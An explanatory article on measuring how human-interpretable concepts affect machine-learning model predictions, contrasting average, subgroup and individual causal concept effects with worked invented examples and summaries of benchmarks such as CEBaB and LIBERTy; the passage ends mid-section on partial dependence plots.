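# Individual, subgroup and average effects of concepts on model predictions

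## What is the effect of a concept on a model's prediction?

A concept effect is the change in a machine-learning model's prediction when one human-interpretable property of its input changes. For example, if a model predicts star ratings from the text of restaurant reviews, the effect of service quality is the change in the predicted rating when a review written after bad service is replaced with the one the same diner would have written if the service had been good. Researchers use concept effects to explain models whose internal workings are too large for anyone to read through. The mathematics comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies questions like how much a drug lowers blood pressure.

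### From circumstances to prediction

Most models in this literature are classifiers, which take an input X, usually a text or an image, and return a vector f(X) containing the probability of each class. For a rating from one to five stars, the vector might be (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20), and changing the service from bad to good might change it to (0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.40, 0.45). The concept effect is the entry-by-entry difference, (−0.04, −0.06, −0.10, −0.05, +0.25). Its entries add up to zero because any probability that one class gains comes from the others. When the classes have an order, researchers sometimes compare only the most probable class before and after the change. Here that class goes from four stars to five, an effect of one star.

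A concept, written C, is a property that people can name and that can take two or more values. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark built from restaurant reviews, uses four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review does not mention it. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. A concept is more abstract than the words that express it. For example, complaints about a rude waiter and a forty-minute wait for the bill both express negative service, even if they share no words.

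To talk about changing a concept, we need an account of how inputs are produced, called the data-generating process. For a review, this process starts with a particular person eating at a particular restaurant on a particular evening. Abraham and colleagues represent all of these background circumstances with a single variable, u. The circumstances partly determine the concepts (a short-staffed evening makes for slow service), and they also affect the writing directly, since some diners are chatty and others terse. Concepts and circumstances together produce the review, which is then given to the model. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes photographs in the same way, with objects, background, lighting and camera jointly producing the pixels. Someone labelling reviews works from text to concept, but in the causal account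 the bad service leads to the complaint about it.

Anyone with access to the model can experiment directly on the last step of this chain, from text to prediction, by running the model on any text they like. The earlier steps, from an evening out to a written review, don't allow such direct experiments. Researchers can get around this by building the whole process themselves, as Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did in *LIBERTy*. In their simulated worlds, equations with random noise set the concept values of a fictional nurse, patient or job applicant. A program then draws a persona and a narrative template, and the language model GPT-4o writes the document from all these inputs. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice so that the same inputs always give the same text.

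### Changing a concept and finding it different

An intervention, written do(C = c'), sets concept C to the value c' inside the data-generating process, whatever value it would otherwise have had, and lets the rest of the process run. Goyal and colleagues write the process for images as two equations:

(C0, C1, …, Ck) = h(εC)

I = g(C0, C1, …, Ck, εI)

The first line produces the concepts from random noise. The second produces the image I from the concepts and further, independent noise. Intervening means inserting the line C0 = a between them, which overwrites the value that h produced. Everything else stays as it was.

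Comparing the model's average output on existing reviews of good and bad service is much easier than intervening, but it doesn't isolate the effect of service, because the two groups of reviews also differ in other ways. For example, a restaurant owner who hires good waiters has probably hired good cooks too, so the reviews that describe good service probably also tend to describe better food.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that 80% of the reviews with good service also describe good food, compared with 20% of the reviews with bad service, and that the model's output depends only on food. It gives a high rating with probability 0.9 when the food is good and 0.3 when it is bad. The average probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for the reviews with good service and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for those with bad service. The gap of 0.36 looks like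 a sizeable effect of service, but changing the service described in any of these reviews would not change the prediction. The gap is due to confounding, which means that something else, here the way the restaurant is run, influences both the concept under study and the rest of the input.

Ratings of different aspects are correlated in real reviews too. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (2019) reports an average correlation of 71.8% between aspect ratings in about 1.6 million beer reviews. In 140,000 hotel reviews the average is 63.0%, and the most correlated pair of aspects reaches 86.5%. Comparing only reviews with equally good food would remove the problem in the invented example, but this method works only for confounders that have been measured. In *Effects of Multi-Aspect Online Reviews with Unobserved Confounders*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2021) give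 consumers' personal preferences as an example of a confounder that usually isn't recorded, and they note that nobody can verify the assumption that no such hidden confounder exists.

Goyal and colleagues measured the gap between the two approaches in a simple, controlled setting. Each image showed a single bar, horizontal or vertical, coloured red or green, and a small network learned to classify the bar's orientation. Because the researchers drew the images, they could recolour a bar without changing its position or width and record the change in the output. They repeated this with training sets in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees.

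| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Gap between red and green images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The first row works like the restaurant example. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red images and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so a classifier that responds only to orientation will still show a gap of about 0.2 between the colours. In the other rows colour does affect the output, but the simple comparison overstates its effect by 0.3 to 0.5. More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. TCAV finds a direction for the concept in the network's internal representations and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. In a test where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, it gave colour the maximum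 score of 1.0, even though recolouring the bars did not change the output.

An intervention on one concept can either hold the other concepts fixed or let them change in response. Goyal and colleagues hold them fixed, an assumption that they admit fails when two concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues let them change. In their simulated job applications, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, so an intervention on gender can alter those as well before GPT-4o writes the new text. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, describe the distinction in terms of mediators, the concepts through which another concept acts. Letting the mediators vary gives the total effect, and holding them fixed gives the direct effect. Two figures for "the effect of gender" on the same classifier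 can therefore differ and both be correct.

A text can express a concept, such as a waiter's friendliness, in many ways. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text is therefore a compound treatment, which changes the wording along with the concept.

### The average concept effect

Statisticians call the two sides of such a comparison potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to observational data. A person would have one income at forty if they went to college and another if they did not, and the effect of college on that person is the difference. Gat and colleagues apply this idea to models by treating the concept as the treatment and the prediction as the outcome. Each dining experience then has one potential outcome for every value of the service concept: the model's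 output on the review the diner would have written after good service, after bad service, or without mentioning service. We could find the effect by running the model on two of these reviews and comparing the outputs, but the diner wrote only one.

Goyal and colleagues defined their quantity over the whole population of inputs. The average concept effect, which they named the Causal Concept Effect or CaCE, is

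CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c')] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. In words: set the concept to c' for every input the process could produce and average the model's outputs, do the same with the concept set to c, and subtract. The original definition covers a concept that is either present or absent, and the same paper extends it to any pair of values. Swapping c and c' flips the sign. Replace each do(C = c) with a plain C = c and the formula turns into the misleading comparison of two piles. In causal inference the same quantity, with a medical treatment or a job-training scheme in place of the concept, is the average treatment effect.

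The effect of a concept depends on both the classifier and the process that generates the data. Goyal and colleagues show this with a subscript g on the expectation, where g is the equation that produces the image. For example, the effect of "car" on the same classifier may differ between photographs of real streets with cars in them and photographs onto which someone has pasted a fixed picture of a car, because the two sets come from different processes.

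Goyal and colleagues wanted an average because they were asking about a whole class of predictions, "what drives the decision to classify an image as BICYCLE?" Explanations of single predictions already existed, and they thought these were useful for investigating particular cases. They considered a summary of the whole class more informative for judging how robust a classifier is overall or deciding whether to deploy it. They also thought confounding did the most damage to summaries. In their motivating example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, but the classifier's output for "bicycle" barely changes when someone edits the cars out. A method that relies on correlations may still use "car" to explain the bicycle predictions, even though the average concept effect of "car" would be close to zero.

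### An effect on the model, which may differ from the effect in the world

A concept effect describes how a model behaves. This is separate from how the concept affects people, such as how service influences diners' opinions, and *CEBaB* allows a direct comparison of the two. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite real reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. Five workers then gave each version a star rating. The researchers also trained BERT, an existing language model, further to predict the stars and ran the versions through it. The table gives the average change, in stars, when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

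| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the effects on the model and on human raters well aligned. The order of the aspects is the same in both, and the sizes nearly match for food and noise. For service, though, the effect on the model is about 45% larger than the effect on human raters, a large difference for anyone hoping to infer diners' preferences from the classifier.

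A concept can also affect a model's prediction less than it affects the true label. Toker and colleagues know the true effects in their simulated worlds because they wrote the equations. They measured each effect by adding up the absolute changes across all classes. By this measure, an applicant's age had an effect of 0.913 on the true hiring label but only 0.355 on GPT-4o's prediction. GPT-4o was not trained on the simulated data, so there was no particular reason to expect the two to match, and Toker and colleagues suspect that its developers deliberately reduced its sensitivity to demographic concepts. But the effect was also too small, at 0.613, for DeBERTa, a smaller model that was trained on those data.

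A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, either. In the same simulated world, an applicant's race influences the hiring label, and most people would prefer a screening model that didn't reproduce this. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that it is sometimes appropriate for a medical model to rely partly on a patient's demographics. Their tests measure how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether it should be. A restaurant owner may not care about either column of the table. Cheng and colleagues study how the sentiments in reviews affect a restaurant's real ratings and number of customers, which experiments on a classifier can't measure.

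The service figure for BERT, 1.42, is the average difference between the most probable star class before and after the change. Each review moves by a whole number of stars, so some must have moved by one star or less and others by two or more. Rounding could account for part of this variation, since the same shift in probabilities may move one review into the next class and leave another where it was. We can't tell from the average whether the probabilities themselves shift by the same amount for every review.

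## How do average, subgroup and individual effects differ, and which question does each answer?

To ask whether the effect of service varies from review to review, we first need to define it for a single review. Abraham and colleagues call this quantity the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Take a review x that a diner wrote in background circumstances u, when the concept had the value c. The effect of changing c to c' is

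ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c', U = u)] − f(x)

The first term is the model's expected output on the review the diner would have written about the same evening if the concept had been c'. The second term is the model's output on the review the diner actually wrote.

Only the first term is an expectation. If the circumstances determine every word of the review, this makes no difference, because there is only one text to average over. If they leave some of the wording to chance, the formula compares an average over many possible reviews with the one review the diner wrote. "Changing" bad service to bad service could then have an effect, just because the actual review was harsher than this diner's typical one. To avoid this ambiguity, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, define the effect on a particular unit, such as a school that adopts a new curriculum,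 on a particular occasion separately from the average effect on that unit over all the occasions that could have occurred.

### From one input to a group

The other effects are averages of individual ones. Let f_c(u) be the model's expected output on the input that circumstances u would produce with the concept set to c. The conditional concept effect for inputs with a characteristic Z = z, such as reviews of cafés, is

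E[f_c'(u) − f_c(u) | Z = z]

Dropping the condition gives the average effect for the whole population. The characteristic that defines a subgroup describes the original input, which matters if the intervention can change that characteristic. For example, better service might shorten a review by reducing complaints, so the subgroup of long reviews contains those that were long before the change.

The table shows six invented diners. The two middle columns give the probability of a high rating that a model would assign to each diner's review after bad service and after good service.

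| Diner | Place | Actual service | Output if bad | Output if good | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café | Bad | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Café | Good | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Café | Good | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Restaurant | Bad | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Restaurant | Bad | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Restaurant | Good | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The average effect is 0.25, although none of the six diners has an individual effect of 0.25. The conditional effect is 0.10 for cafés and 0.40 for restaurants. Weighting these by each group's share of the population gives the average effect again, 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. This holds whenever every input belongs to exactly one group, because the calculation averages the same individual effects in two steps.

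The conditional effects can also be used to recalculate the average effect when the population changes. Suppose a company runs the model on a site where 90% of the reviews are about cafés. If the effect within each group stays the same, the average effect falls to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13.

### Inputs that already had the value

The ICaCE formula starts from a review that actually had the value c. Averaging it over all such reviews gives the effect among the inputs that had c, which can differ from the population average. In the table, the average effect of good rather than bad service is 0.33 for diners 1, 4 and 5, who had bad service, and 0.17 for the three diners who had good service.

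Medical statisticians make the same distinction. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) lists the average treatment effect on the treated as the quantity to use when we care only about the people who received a treatment. If bad service is the treatment, this effect is −0.33 here because it measures the change from good service to bad.

The averages differ because diners with bad service are mostly in restaurants, where service has a larger effect. They would be equal if the average effect were the same whatever service diners originally received. Assigning service at random would guarantee this in a large population, as would an effect that is the same for everyone. Neither is likely for real reviews, in which the same circumstances can influence both the service and how the diner writes about it.

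A concept with three values adds another group, the inputs that had neither c nor c'. The population average is then

P(bad) × effect among bad + P(good) × effect among good + P(unmentioned) × effect among unmentioned

where each effect is that of changing bad to good. The last group can be large. Of the 9,541 texts with noise labels in *CEBaB*, 5,883 do not mention noise at all.

Toker and colleagues include this group in their definition of the empirical average. For every input in the dataset, whatever its original value, they subtract the model's output on the version with c from its output on the version with c'. If the input had neither value, both versions are counterfactual. Gat and colleagues use an equivalent formula with a separate sum for each of the three groups. Both formulas weight each group by its share of the data.

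*CEBaB* averages over edit pairs. Each pair is two versions of the same review that differ in one concept, and sometimes both versions are edited. In the toy example about the excellent lobster, one edit makes the lobster terrible and another removes the mention of it. The two edited reviews form a pair for changing food from negative to unknown, even though the diner liked the food. Such a pair doesn't quite fit the definition of the individual effect, which compares a counterfactual review with the actual one.

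Abraham and colleagues also treat the effect of a reversed change as the same number with the opposite sign. This is correct for a fixed set of pairs, but generally not for averages over inputs that started with a given value. In the table, improving the service raises the output by 0.33 for diners who had bad service, while worsening it lowers the output by 0.17 for diners who had good service. The *CEBaB* average therefore mixes inputs with different original values, in proportions that depend on which edits the crowdworkers made. If effects vary with the original value, this average can differ from both the population average and the effect among inputs that had c.

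### What stays the same when the concept changes

Gat and colleagues define the individual effect with a formula that looks almost the same as the one in *CEBaB*:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c')] − f(x)

The difference is that the text x has replaced the circumstances u. A text rarely determines the circumstances that produced it, so the expectation averages over all the circumstances that could have, weighted by how probable each is given the text.

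The same paper gives an example of when this matters. A patient writes to an online clinic about a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste, and a classifier estimates the probability of several diseases. The sore throat could come from the coughing or from a separate disease. We want to know how the classifier's output would change if the cough were mild, including the effect of any resulting change in the sore throat.

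Suppose the estimated probability of the separate disease would fall by 0.30 if the soreness disappeared along with the cough, and would stay the same if it didn't. For each patient, the individual effect in *CEBaB* is then either −0.30 or 0, depending on what caused the soreness. If the message fits both explanations equally well, Gat and colleagues' formula gives −0.15, which isn't the effect for either kind of patient. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite the message with a milder cough and told it that the cough could affect the throat. One version left the throat painful and another reduced the pain to slight soreness. They recommend generating several versions because a single one could give a biased estimate.

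Strictly speaking, the formula that starts from the text defines a conditional effect, where the shared characteristic is the input's exact wording. It agrees with the *CEBaB* definition if the text contains all the information about the circumstances that matters for the counterfactual, or if what the text leaves undetermined doesn't affect the model's output. The two definitions also give the same average over the population, because the effect given a text is an average of the effects given the circumstances.

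Toker and colleagues hold fixed the recorded exogenous variables, which in their simulated worlds are the random noise in each concept's equation, the persona and the narrative template. For a simulated patient, the equations and the recorded noise value for sore throat would determine whether the throat stays sore after the cough improves. Within the simulation, this matches the *CEBaB* definition because these variables make up all the circumstances.

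If GPT-4o's word choice were random, the original and the counterfactual would no longer match. Toker and colleagues explain that the two texts would often have entirely different stories, for reasons unrelated to the concept. They suggest averaging over several counterfactuals as one alternative.

Nobody has a complete record of u for a real review. The crowdworkers who edited reviews for *CEBaB* knew only what they read in the text about the evening, so the effects measured from their edits are probably closer to Gat and colleagues' definition than to the one in the *CEBaB* paper.

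### A narrow subgroup is still a group

Adding more characteristics to a conditional effect does not turn it into an individual effect, even when the description fits only one person. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. *Causality Learning* (2020), a paper on interpretable machine learning, defines the "individual treatment effect" as a difference in expected outcomes given an instance's recorded characteristics, which is a conditional effect. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) uses "individualized" for the same kind of quantity, though it notes that a truly individual effect can never be observed.

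The conditional effect is an average over everything the data-generating process could produce with those characteristics. Having only one such input in the dataset doesn't change that. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, shows how large the gap can be. In one example, the effect of a treatment on a person is

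1 + x + z

where x is in the data and z is not. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, x with a standard deviation of 1 and z with a standard deviation of 3. If their correlation is −1/3, the expected value of z for a person with a given x is exactly −x. The conditional effect is then 1 for every value of x, so the treatment appears to help everyone equally. But the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and about 36% of them are negative.

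More data on x and the outcome would not help estimate the effect on a particular person. In simulations with a correlation of −0.3, Vegetabile's regression recovered the conditional effect accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.013, but that was not the effect on any particular person.

The answer can also depend on which characteristics we choose. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1, and the three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average effect is x₁² + 1 among people who share a value of x₁ and 3 − x₂² among people who share a value of x₂. For someone with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the first formula gives an effect of +5 for "people like you" and the second gives −6. This person's own effect is z² − 4, which could be positive or negative. Both conditional effects are correct, and a randomised experiment could estimate either.

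Bynum and colleagues found similar disagreements using data on New York City's public high schools. They fitted models to the data and simulated randomised trials of an intervention meant to change the share of students who take college entrance exams. The analyst could see each school's size, its ratio of counsellors to students and whether it offered two kinds of advanced course, but not neighbourhood poverty, household income or eligibility for subsidised lunches. For a high percentage of schools, the conditional and individual effects had opposite signs, one indicating benefit and the other harm. Confounding can't explain this, because the simulated treatment was random.

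The same problem arises when the recorded characteristics are concept labels. S-Learner, one of the explainers tested on *CEBaB*, predicts a model's output from the labels alone. If two reviews both have good food, bad service and no mention of ambiance or noise, S-Learner predicts the same effect for both, even if one mentions the slow service in passing and the other complains about it for three paragraphs. The model being explained takes the full text as input and may respond quite differently to the two. A conditional effect is guaranteed to equal the individual one only if the characteristics include everything that makes the effect vary. That is possible in a simulation with a full record of its random inputs, but hard to establish anywhere else.

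### Which effect should an explanation report?

Abraham and colleagues believe that the most practical question in explainable AI is why a model produced its output for an actual input. They therefore scored explainers on individual effects and did not test how well the explainers estimated average effects. Goyal and colleagues preferred a summary of a whole class for judging a model's robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. Toker and colleagues compare explanations of single predictions with individual effects, and explanations of a model's general behaviour with population effects.

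Individual effects contain more information than averages, because they determine every average but can't be recovered from the averages alone. But averages are easier to get right. Gat and colleagues prove that an explainer based on approximate counterfactuals gives the correct average in expectation if its errors average zero, even if it is wrong about every input.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Best of both worlds* that a single method should provide both individual and general explanations, so that people can compare one example with the average of its class. Their user study found this more useful than no explanation or a general explanation alone. Their scores come from the network's internal representations, not from interventions on a concept, so the study supports showing both explanations together more than it supports any particular definition of the effect.

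Which effect is best seems to depend on who is asking. Suppose a screening model rejects a woman's job application, and she wants to know whether her gender made a difference. The average effect of gender over all applicants doesn't answer her question, since the effect on her could be much larger or smaller. The average among women with similar education and experience is more relevant, but Vegetabile's examples show that it could have the opposite sign from the effect on her. The individual effect answers her question, so Abraham and colleagues are right in this case.

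Even then, someone has to choose between the direct and the total effect of her gender. The company also knows only what she wrote in her application, so it can at most estimate an average over the applicants who might have written the same thing. Presenting that average as a fact about her would be misleading.

A developer choosing between two screening models needs a summary over many applicants. Gat and colleagues suggest that developers could rank models by their vulnerability to biases such as gender bias. Individual effects are useful here only for computing the summary. The most relevant average is probably the effect among women, because it describes how the model would affect real female applicants. The population average also includes what would happen to the male applicants if they were women.

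Even the right average may not show how much an effect varies between individuals. Suppose one model lowers every woman's score by 0.02 compared with what she would have received as a man. Another lowers the scores of one woman in ten by 0.20 and doesn't change the rest. The average effect among women is −0.02 for both models, but I expect most developers to care about the difference. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) raises a similar problem in medicine, with a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. A positive average effect isn't enough to decide whether regulators should approve the drug.

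Auditors often need conditional effects because they can reveal this kind of concentration if the affected women share a recorded trait, such as a career break. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, note that a model can succeed overall while performing poorly for rare users or less represented languages, and they recommend evaluating it on the groups that matter for its use. But they warn against searching through many groups and then estimating the effects on the same data. Small groups are especially risky because their effects are hard to estimate and large differences easily appear by chance. An auditor who suspects a problem with career breaks should therefore define that group before looking at the results, or check the finding on new applications.

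## How can an average effect near zero hide large individual effects?

Individual effects with opposite signs cancel when we average them. Suppose a model reads product reviews and estimates the probability that the reviewer gave a good rating. The concept is whether the review mentions a low price. The table shows the model's output on two versions of each of four invented reviews.

| Product | Type of goods | Price not mentioned | Low price mentioned | Effect |
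|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing-up liquid | Everyday | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 |
| Phone charger | Everyday | 0.68 | 0.88 | +0.20 |
| Handbag | Luxury | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Perfume | Luxury | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.20 |

A low price makes washing-up liquid better value, but a cheap designer handbag may be a fake, so a model could plausibly learn both patterns from real reviews. The average output is 0.64 in both columns, so the average concept effect is exactly 0, even though mentioning the price changes every prediction by at least 0.20. The conditional effects are +0.25 for everyday goods and −0.25 for luxury goods. The mean absolute effect, which averages the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs, is 0.25.

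The variance of the effects is their average squared distance from the overall average. Since that average is 0, the variance is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.065. This is the sum of the variance between subgroups and the variance within them. Each subgroup average lies 0.25 from the overall average, so the variance between subgroups is 0.25² = 0.0625. Each review's effect lies 0.05 from its subgroup's average, so the variance within subgroups is 0.05² = 0.0025. The type of goods therefore accounts for 96% of the variance.

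In *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016) similarly split the variation in treatment effects in randomised experiments into a systematic part, which recorded characteristics explain, and an idiosyncratic remainder. The systematic share of the variation is like the R² of a regression, but in a real experiment they can only bound it.

The split depends on which subgroups we choose. Suppose the reviews of the washing-up liquid and the handbag are long and the other two are short. The average effect is then 0 in both subgroups, so all of the variance lies within them. An auditor who checked only the overall average and the averages by length would find no effect.

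### Where a change of sign comes from

The effects in the table have opposite signs because of an interaction, which means that the effect of one property depends on another. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which many classifiers compute before converting the result to a probability. The numbers in the table fit the formula

log-odds = h + 1.24 × P − 2.48 × P × L

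where P is 1 if the review mentions a low price, L is 1 for luxury goods and h is the contribution of everything else in the review. The last term is the interaction. For everyday goods it is zero, so mentioning the price adds 1.24 to the log-odds. For luxury goods the mention subtracts 1.24. Without the interaction term, it would add 1.24 for all four reviews and every effect would be positive.

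The same argument works for any additive model, in which the output is a sum g(C) + h(rest of the input). Changing the concept from c to c' leaves h unchanged, so the output changes by g(c') − g(c) for every input. Converting the sum to a probability can change the size of the effect but not its sign, since a higher sum always gives a higher probability.

This conversion explains the smaller differences in the table. Mentioning the price adds the same 1.24 to the log-odds of both everyday reviews, but the probability rises less for the phone charger, which starts at 0.68, than for the washing-up liquid, which starts at 0.35. A review starting at 0.95 would gain only about 0.035. This shrinking of effects near 0 and 1 is called saturation. In this example, saturation causes all the variation within subgroups, and the interaction causes all the variation between them.

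With three or more classes, however, a concept can raise the probability of a class for one input and lower it for another without any interaction in the scores that the model converts to probabilities. Suppose better service moves the prediction for one review from mostly one star to mostly three, and for another from mostly three stars to mostly five. The probability of three stars rises for the first review and falls for the second, even though better service raises the predicted rating of both. We should therefore check a quantity such as the expected number of stars before concluding that a concept works in opposite directions on two inputs.

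An effect may reverse because of a property that isn't on the list of concepts. "Only £5, what a bargain" and "only £5, and it shows" both mention a low price, but the context makes the first praise and the second a complaint. If nobody has labelled this difference, the effect of mentioning a low price still varies within every subgroup that the labels can define.

### No effect on average, or no effect on any input

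"The concept has no effect" can mean that the average effect is zero, which is Neyman's null hypothesis, or that the effect is zero for every unit, which is Fisher's sharp null hypothesis. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) compares the two. Fisher's null implies Neyman's, but Neyman's implies Fisher's only if the effect is the same for every unit. The four reviews satisfy Neyman's null but not Fisher's, because their effects average to zero even though each one is nonzero.

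According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), Neyman apparently saw less practical use in detecting effects on particular units when the average effect was zero. That view is reasonable for a farmer comparing two fertilisers who cares only about the total harvest, but much less so when the units are people, because each person's own outcome matters.

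Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online platforms, which often test a change by showing the old version to some users and the new version to others. If half of the users in each group click, the average effect is zero. The change may affect nobody, or it may affect everybody, with half of the users clicking only on the new version and the other half only on the old one. If each user's two responses were instead independent, like two coin flips, a quarter of users would click only on the old version, and the change would lose their clicks. Kallus concludes that a zero average effect is not enough to call a change harmless.

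A test of the sharp null can still miss individual effects if it relies on averages. A common version compares the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups with the differences that other random assignments would produce if the treatment did nothing. Opposite effects cancel in this statistic. In one of Ding's simulations, the individual effects of 100 units varied widely around a small positive average. The test rejected the sharp null in only 8 of 1,000 random assignments, although the null was false in all of them. A test on a model's average outputs could similarly miss a concept that changes many predictions.

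Researchers who have both versions of a text can compare the model's outputs for each pair. A single pair can refute the sharp null if its outputs differ by more than the noise floor, which is the apparent effect that remains when nothing relevant has changed.

### Measures that keep what the average loses

A report can give several other numbers alongside the average, but each leaves out some information. The table compares them on the four reviews and on three other invented sets of effects.

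| Individual effects | Average | Variance | Share negative | Mean absolute effect | Positive contribution | Negative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30, +0.20, −0.30, −0.20 | 0 | 0.065 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +0.10, +0.10, +0.10, −0.30 | 0 | 0.030 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| +0.65, +0.55, +0.15, +0.05 | 0.35 | 0.065 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

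The variance is the same in the first and last rows, even though half the effects in the first row are negative and none in the last row are. Variance measures how much the effects differ from each other, and they can differ while all having the same sign. The mean absolute effect is the same in the first two rows, so it can't distinguish a concept that helps everyone equally from one that helps half and harms half.

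The share of negative effects shows how many inputs a change harms, but it counts a fall of 0.001 the same as a fall of 0.30. Kallus's general definition includes a threshold, so an auditor could count only falls of more than 0.05, for example. The share also depends on which output we use. If the model labels a review "good" whenever the probability is above 0.5, mentioning the price changes the washing-up liquid review from "bad" to "good" and the handbag review from "good" to "bad". The other two labels stay the same, so the share of negative effects is 25%, compared with 50% for the probabilities.

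The last two columns use measures that Kawakami and Tian (2026) define in *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* for treatments with continuous outcomes. The positive contribution is the share of units with a positive effect multiplied by the average size of those effects. The negative contribution is the same calculation for the negative effects, written as a positive number. The average effect is the positive contribution minus the negative one. In the third row, the contributions are 75% × 0.10 and 25% × 0.30. Both equal 0.075, so the average effect is zero.

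The two contributions add up to the mean absolute effect, so anyone who knows the average and the mean absolute effect can calculate both. Reporting them separately makes the gains and losses easier to see, but doesn't show whether a loss comes from a few large effects or many small ones. Showing that also requires the share of negative effects, which among women would be 100% for the first of the two screening models in the previous section and 10% for the second.

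Kawakami and Tian also apply their measures to medical costs. For 30-year-old, non-smoking men with one child, they estimate that raising body mass index by 3 would increase annual costs by $357 on average, though the confidence interval is wide and includes zero. Assuming that this would not change how the men rank by cost, they estimate that cost increases add $508 to the average and decreases subtract $151. Without that assumption, these amounts could be as large as $2,445 and $2,087, so the same average is consistent with much larger increases and decreases that nearly cancel.

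### Averaging before or after taking absolute values

Absolute values prevent cancellation only if you take them before averaging. For the four reviews, the average of the absolute effects is 0.25, but the absolute value of the average effect is 0. The absolute value of the average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, and the two are equal only if no two effects have opposite signs.

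Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute causal concept effect" to measure how strongly a concept influences a model, regardless of which values the concept changes between. They average the effect of each change over inputs, take the absolute values, and average those over the possible changes. For BERT's star predictions, changing food from negative to positive adds 1.90 stars on average, removing a negative mention adds 1.00, and removing a positive mention subtracts 0.82. Applying the definition to these figures gives (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.82) / 3 = 1.24 stars.

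The measure uses absolute values because each change and its reverse would otherwise cancel. However, opposite effects on different inputs can still cancel. For the change from no mention of price to a low price in the four reviews, the measure is still 0.

The corresponding error measure in the same paper compares the absolute concept effect with the explainer's predictions, but takes the absolute values of the predictions before averaging them. If an explainer predicted all four effects perfectly, its predictions would therefore average 0.25, while the reference value is 0. This doesn't affect the paper's results, since Abraham and colleagues did not score explainers on absolute effects.

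Toker and colleagues use both orders, for different purposes. To compute their importance score, which ranks concepts by their general influence on a model, they take the average effect of each change, add up its absolute values across the output classes, and then average over the changes. For their sensitivity score, which gave the earlier figures for an applicant's age, they add up the absolute values for each input before averaging.

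For the four reviews, the importance score is 0 and the sensitivity score is 0.50. The sensitivity score is twice the mean absolute effect because it counts both the change in the probability of "good" and the equally large change in the probability of "not good". Ranking concepts by importance would put the low price last, even below a concept that shifted every prediction by 0.01 in the same direction.

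A sensitivity score can be high whether or not the individual effects cancel. For example, when GPT-4o predicts workplace violence from simulated interviews with nurses, its sensitivity to the nurse's race is 0.724, so changing race moves about 0.36 of the probability between classes on average. Those changes could favour the same class every time or different classes for different nurses. Calculating the average effect and the sensitivity score on the same inputs and changes would help to distinguish these cases, since a large gap between the two suggests cancellation. But noise also widens the gap, because random errors tend to cancel in an average of signed effects and not in an average of absolute values.

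### Flat curves in feature-effect plots

Researchers who explain models of tabular data encountered this problem before the work on concepts began. A partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature, such as the age of a house. To draw it, we set the feature to the same value in every row, average the model's predictions, and repeat for other values.

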